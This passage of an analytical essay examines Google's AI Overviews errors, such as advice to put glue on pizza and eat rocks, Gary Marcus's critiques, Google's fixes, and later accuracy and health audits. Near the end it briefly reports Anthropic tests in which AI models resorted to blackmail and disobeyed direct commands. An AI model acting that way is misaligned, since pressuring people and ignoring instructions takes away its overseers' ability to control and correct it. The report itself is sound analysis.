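The paraphrase adds little to this argument, though. Copying an essay and changing a few words does not show whether a student understands the subject. Clustering can explain how a model swaps one word for another, but that does not mean models do nothing else. Hinton made this objection in a later exchange on X, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Response to Gary Marcus* (2026). He called it stupid to say that LLMs "JUST" regurgitate their training data, and he attributed to Marcus the line "It gloms on to different clusters of text. That is all." Marcus's own concession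 that pastiche is an analogy is hard to reconcile with "that is all".

Marcus probably went too far in also inferring that the model had no knowledge of the matter. For Proof News' *Don't Ask AI Which Rocks You Can Lick*, a tester asked five leading models about rocks, and Gemini gave the most accurate answers. The sample was small, and the Gemini version tested may not have been the one in Google Search. Still, the result suggests that Gemini could answer questions about rocks sensibly when asked directly, and that the search product failed to use this knowledge when it had a page recommending rocks as food. Wan and colleagues had seen much the same in their step-by-step test with pictures.

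Failing to apply knowledge it has is a real defect in a system, and Marcus has described this defect elsewhere. In *Further Trouble in Hinton City*, he cited a study in which trivial changes, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice test, shifted models' scores enough to alter their rankings. He took this as a sign of shallow understanding. The study is better evidence for his view than the glue answer, because it compares the same model on the same questions.

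### The ranking or the model?

Shah thought the pizza error began with retrieval, because the Reddit post matched the words of the query without being good advice. He also blamed the writing stage, saying that the model does not check the text it receives. "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right," he said. The programmer Simon Willison put more of the blame on the model, writing in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* that "gullibility is a fundamental trait of all LLMs."

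Better ranking would have kept the glue out of the answer, since the web has plenty of serious advice about pizza. It has much less about eating rocks. Newton suggested that Google could get a long way by dropping The Onion from its news sources, but that alone would have left ResFrac's copy in place, on a site run by people who know about rocks. After recommending a daily rock, the answer noted that "some say" pebbles can get stuck in the large intestine. The system evidently had a sound objection available but presented it as a minority opinion.

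Google also made errors when its sources were good. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslim presidents the US had had, and Google answered one, Barack Obama. It had drawn on a chapter in an academic book whose title posed this as a question, and Mitchell said the system had taken the chapter to mean the opposite of what its author argued. A search about the cost of commuting in the San Francisco area returned "$16 - $25 per hour", which was what a gig worker in the linked article earned downtown. Better ranking of sources would not have prevented these mistakes. Proof News considered such less obvious errors more worrying than the glue advice because people might believe them.

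The June search produced the same kind of error. Reporters had mocked the advice to put glue on pizza, and the summary repeated the advice without the mockery. A model that could tell whether a statement was meant as a sincere claim would have avoided this error, the Obama error and the original glue answer, so the model is mostly to blame. But the software behind featured snippets makes the same mistake without generating any text, so the weakness is not unique to LLMs.

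Google's older results also let readers judge the sources for themselves, a check that AI Overviews removed. A person who clicked on the Reddit thread would see that it was a forum and that the cook's name was "fucksmith". A single answer in Google's own voice therefore needed better ranking than a list of links did. The newsletter Indicator expected Google to fix the embarrassing cases by favouring better sources and showing fewer summaries, but saw a deeper problem in how the summaries combined their sources. It tried searches about "mewing", a tongue posture that supposedly sharpens the jawline. One summary recommended 20 to 30 minutes a day for a 16-year-old boy, and another opened with the benefits that "some people" claim and put the experts' doubts further down.

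Suzan Verberne, who works on language processing at Leiden University, thought the model could do better if Google instructed it to assess the quality of each retrieved page before writing, or trained it to recognise questions it cannot answer. If that worked reliably, the glue answer would be more a design mistake than proof of what LLMs cannot do. Verberne offered no measurements, and the problem has not gone away. TechSpot reported that a BBC journalist published false claims on a blog and found Google repeating them the next day.

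### Fixes and removals

Reid said Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It had improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and humour, and reduced the use of forum posts and other user-written content where they might mislead. It had also restricted the kinds of query that produce a summary, with extra limits on health queries.

By then users had noticed that embarrassing summaries vanished soon after someone posted them. On 24 May the technology news site The Verge, which also interviewed Marcus for the article, reported that Google was manually disabling AI Overviews for particular searches. Reid wrote that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one" and that Google works on updates that cover broad sets of queries. This is compatible with The Verge's report if "simply" means that Google does more than fix individual queries, and her post also mentions established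 processes for removing answers that break Google's policies. Full Fact noted that Google had long removed some featured snippets by hand after complaints. Google therefore used both manual removals and broader updates, though a reader who saw only Reid's sentence would underestimate the manual part.

Estimates of how far Google cut back the summaries vary widely. The marketing firm BrightEdge reported a fall from 84% of searches to 15%, as Roytburg (2024) described in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*. Google disputed the numbers and said the sample was unrepresentative. Android Authority reported a fall from 27% to 11%. Google itself said it had added restrictions, so it clearly did cut the summaries back.

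Reid also said that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. She defined a violation as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules. Most false statements are none of these, so the figure is not an error rate. If, hypothetically, 7 million different queries each produced a summary and 1% of the summaries were wrong, 70,000 summaries would be wrong, and Google could still truthfully report a single violation or none. The figure also covers only violations that Google found, and it counts each distinct query once, however many people typed it, so it does not show how many people saw a bad answer. Reid gave no number for accuracy, saying only that AI Overviews was on a par with featured snippets.

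Most of Google's changes are guardrails in Marcus's sense. A detector for nonsensical queries is a filter in front of the model, and a ban on summaries for certain topics is a cruder one. Limiting satire and forum posts instead changes the material the model receives, but it does not help the model recognise a joke either. It can also exclude useful material, since Reid called forums a great source of first-hand information. The return of the glue advice in June looks like the failure Marcus predicts. The query was worded differently, and the advice now came from news sites, which a limit on jokes and forum posts would not catch. The evidence was one screenshot, however, and reporters at Fortune and Android Authority could not get the AI summary to appear again.

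Guardrails are also easier to add to search than to a chatbot. If ChatGPT wrongly refuses a harmless question, the user gets no answer, but if Google wrongly withholds a summary, the user still gets the ordinary list of links, as everyone did before May 2024. Google could therefore make its filters very cautious, and such filters could block most errors like the glue advice without understanding much.

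## Google's decisions to release and the record since

### What Marcus said about release

In an article The Verge published on 24 May 2024, while users were still sharing AI Overviews' mistakes, Marcus said that AI companies were "selling dreams" that their systems would go from being right 80% of the time to 100%. He thought the last 20% might require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can reason about as widely as a person can. He also said that the models cannot check their own work, and pointed to Meta's withdrawn Galactica as a precedent.

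The Verge's article linked competitive pressure to messy AI releases, but that was the publication's judgement, not Marcus's. His newsletter post on the glue answer was about comprehension and did not discuss whether Google should have waited. He came closer to judging Google's decision in a later interview with Freethink, when he said that companies must not rush such technology.

Still, Marcus's 80-to-100 claim implies that more testing before release would not have been enough. Mitchell and Willner thought Google could have fixed Gemini's pictures with better planning and more work. If Marcus was right about the last 20%, a company in 2024 could release a product that was often wrong, or keep it away from uses where errors matter, but waiting a few months would not have made it reliable.

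### Google's defence of its testing

Google had tested the feature for a year and served more than a billion queries with it before opening it to all US users. In its post of 30 May, Google said the testing had included red-teaming (exercises in which testers try to make a system fail), evaluations on samples of typical queries, and trials on a share of live search traffic. It also said that people were more satisfied with results that included AI Overviews. It explained that the mistakes had got through because "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

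That fits the question about eating rocks better than the one about pizza, since a sample of typical searches should include questions like the second. Errors could also have gone unnoticed in a trial of a billion queries. If one summary in 100,000 had been absurd, the trial would have produced 10,000 absurd summaries, and Google would have learned of them only if someone noticed and complained. After the launch, people went looking for errors and had an audience to share them with.

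In February, after the trouble with Gemini's pictures, Raghavan wrote that he couldn't promise Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or inaccurate results, but that Google would act whenever it found a problem. For reliable information on news and contested topics, he recommended Google Search, "where separate systems surface fresh, high-quality information". Less than three months later, Google put text written by a version of Gemini at the top of Search.

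The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since AI Overviews draws on web pages that Google retrieves and the Gemini chatbot of February often did not. But a promise to correct errors afterwards suits a chatbot, which people choose to open, better than a search engine that shows everyone a summary by default. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, calling it a "huge liability" to show error-prone summaries above the links. Google could have released the same model in a separate tab, which Sap thought would be slightly better.

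The launch also made some users trust Google less. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, a 2025 interview study, five participants said they skipped the summaries. One remembered AI Overviews as the AI that had told people to eat three rocks a day.

### Testing the 80-to-100 claim

Marcus's 80% was a round number, and Google gave no figure in 2024 to check it against. Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models, later measured the accuracy of AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. It ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with single agreed answers that OpenAI had published to test language models. *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's report, put accuracy at 85% in October 2025, when AI Overviews ran on Gemini 2, and 91%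 in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

Webb (2026), *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the method. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the summary and collected the passages it cited. The language model GPT-5 compared the answer with SimpleQA's. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then checked whether the cited passages supported each claim in the summary. Oumi could run the second check only where it could find every cited passage, which left 1,609 summaries from the Gemini 3 round. Of these, 9% gave a wrong answer, 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim, and 39% were right and fully supported.

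Webb also compared the two versions of Gemini on the searches for which Oumi had usable data from both rounds.

| Result on the same 158 searches | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right answer, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

The newspaper gave the figures in the last row as shares of the correct answers. Webb describes them as shares of all 158 summaries, which would make the shares of correct answers about 42% and 60%. The share rises either way, but 158 searches are weak evidence that Google's answers have become harder to verify.

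Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". It objected that one AI had graded another, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that its questions are unlike real searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* added that OpenAI had picked questions on which at least one model had failed, which raises the error rate. It also noted that Oumi had not tested whether people would do better with ordinary search results.

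Webb replied that researchers everywhere, including at Google, use language models as judges, and that Oumi's staff had checked a sample of the judgements by hand. The sample he describes had only 25 accurate summaries. He had a stronger reply about the wrong answers in SimpleQA. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, and Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. Sap thought the complaint about unrealistic questions "somewhat valid", but wanted outsiders to run such tests because a company has a conflict of interest in grading itself. Oumi has an interest too, because a finding that Google's summaries need checking helps it sell a product that checks them. Webb's post promotes HallOumi and offers free credits for Oumi's platform.

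The 91% is therefore a reasonable estimate for hard trivia questions and probably too low for everyday ones. The 39% is harder to interpret because an unsupported claim may still be true, and Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have read more of a page than the passage Google cites, or sources Google doesn't list.

Marcus responded on X by comparing AI search to a car that randomly goes out of control 10% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the harm, since most wrong answers to trivia questions hurt nobody. But it understates how hard the errors are to notice. A driver notices when the car leaves the road, while someone who reads in one of the study's summaries that Bob Marley's house became a museum in 1987 has no reason to suspect that the year was 1986.

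The report's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is less reliable. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. If every search produced a summary and 9% of the summaries were wrong, there would be 51 million wrong answers an hour. But later audits found summaries on between 14% and 52% of searches, depending on the kind of query. At those rates there would be roughly 7 to 27 million, and fewer if ordinary searches are easier than SimpleQA questions.

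Errors fell from 15% to 9% in the four months between the two rounds. Google had covered about half of the last 20% in Marcus's forecast with a system that he would not call AGI. Much of that came from search rather than the model, since Gemini 3 on its own was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own tests. Marcus can fairly say that nobody has reached 100%, and some of the remaining errors are the sort he had in mind. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own list, which included him, but said there was no record of his induction.

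### Later audits

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), at Washington University in St. Louis, avoided the complaint about artificial questions by using searches that were trending on Google. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, they ran 55,393 of these searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 summaries. They used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

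The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and the pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. Oumi had found a third of claims unsupported, but it compared them only with the cited passages and used harder questions. Xu and colleagues could not read posts on Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, so those posts may have supported some of the 7.0%.

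Google had said that AI Overviews generally doesn't hallucinate as other LLM products might. Having 89% of claims supported is consistent with "generally", but an average summary contained about 13 claims, of which 1.4 were unsupported. Most readers of a full summary would therefore probably encounter at least one unsupported claim, unless the errors were heavily concentrated in a few summaries.

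Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cited were on average more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But summaries were not noticeably more faithful when their sources were better. The glue answer had made the choice of sources look like the main problem, but this finding counts against the view that Google can solve it by ranking pages better. It supports Marcus's view that the trouble lies partly in how the model processes text.

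AI Overviews are also inconsistent in the sources they use. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same place and on the same kind of device. The two AI Overviews' source lists scored 0.69 for similarity, where 1 means identical, while the ordinary results scored 0.86. When the researchers reworded a separate set of 200 queries without changing the meaning, such as by turning "what is" into "what's", the scores dropped to 0.49 for AI Overviews and 0.74 for ordinary results.

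This measurement supports Marcus's complaint about trivial changes in wording. It covers the sources, not the accuracy of the answers, and different sets of pages can support the same correct answer. But Grossman and colleagues found that the summaries' text changed more when the sources changed more.

They also found an error similar to the advice to eat rocks. In December 2025, hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua fought, they searched for who had won, and Google named Paul. The only cited source that said so was a satirical sports account on Facebook. The limits on satire and user-written content that Google had announced in 2024 did not prevent the error.

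### Health answers

Google said in May 2024 that it had strong guardrails for health and had just tightened them. The Guardian later showed AI Overviews answers to charities and medical experts, and reported in January 2026 that the feature had advised pancreatic cancer patients against eating fatty food. Specialists warned that the usual recommendation is the reverse and that following the summary could make patients more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Google replied that the "vast majority" of its summaries are factual and that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots, Search Engine Journal reported.

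The Guardian also found summaries that listed normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity, so a patient with a worrying result might think it was fine. Google then withdrew the summaries, but only for the phrases that had been flagged, according to Android Authority. Google said that it does not comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements (Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026)). It had said much the same about the glue. Marcus complains about this kind of patch, which removes one phrase and leaves similar ones in place.

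A newspaper that looks for bad answers can't tell how common they are. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) was more systematic, using 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. AI Overviews answered 84% of them, so the extra limits on health questions still allowed summaries for most of this subject. Only 11% of the summaries suggested seeing a health professional, though some of the questions didn't require one.

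Hu and colleagues' findings also bear on Google's claim that AI Overviews is as accurate as featured snippets. Google showed both on 322 searches, and the two disagreed in about a third of them. Most of the conflicts were over numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, and fewer than 2% of the pairs gave directly opposite answers. The AI summaries were on topic more often than the snippets. But if the two features disagree this often, comparable accuracy is weak assurance that either is reliable.

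The same audit contains some of the best evidence that Google's guardrails work. Hu and colleagues found 157 summaries that Google had left in the page's code but hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden summaries had little to do with the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden summaries also contradicted the snippets far more often, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. Google's filters had evidently picked out worse answers than average after the model wrote them, whether or not the filters had any understanding of medicine.

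The filters miss some errors, both on health and on other topics. In 2026, Australian researchers found that AI Overviews reinforced some conspiracy theories (Ramsay, 2026, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*).

### Can the models check their own work?

Marcus's remark that models cannot check their own work has held up poorly as a general statement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. The Decoder reported that this rate was 38 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 3. If each version failed to answer 400 out of 1,000 questions correctly, the newer one would decline 152 more of them instead of answering wrongly.

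A model can achieve a low rate by declining questions it could have answered, so a low rate does not necessarily mean high accuracy. It also does not show that Gemini checks an answer against the evidence before giving it. But such a large drop between two versions of Gemini suggests that how often a model guesses depends heavily on how a company trains it, and that guessing is not an unavoidable trait of LLMs.

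METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that the best public models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. That length had been doubling about every seven months, a pace that would bring it to roughly a full working day by late 2026. A model probably couldn't complete work of that length without finding and correcting many of its own mistakes. But a model can run code and see it fail, while a search summary has no such test. Success at programming is therefore only indirect evidence that a model could have caught the glue error, which required doubting a page that its own search engine had just supplied.

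Marcus has meanwhile focused more on whether models can be controlled. In his June post *LLMs*, Marcus (2025) repeated that the models "don't know what they don't know", though the fall in Gemini's guessing suggests that training can reduce the problem. He mainly argued that Anthropic's Claude "doesn't really understand its instructions, and it can't keep to them", and that this was not improving. He cited tests by Anthropic in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail and often disobeyed direct commands. Anthropic had designed the tests to provoke such behaviour and had not seen it in real use. Neither the guessing rates nor METR's task lengths measure obedience, so they are not evidence for or against this complaint.

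Marcus said the same to Axios that December, in *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. Developers tell the models not to hallucinate, he said, "and they hallucinate anyway". By his PBS News interview in September 2026, he had turned to regulation.

In the June 2025 post, Marcus had set out four choices for society: carry on and hope, shut LLMs down until someone fixes them, make companies answer for major harms, or build something other than LLMs. He preferred the last and expected to see the third only "in my dreams", at least in the United States. The third has begun on a small scale in Germany, where a court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, as Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* in June 2026. According to Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, two German courts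 were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech by late October. That treatment gives a company a reason to withhold doubtful summaries before anyone complains about them.
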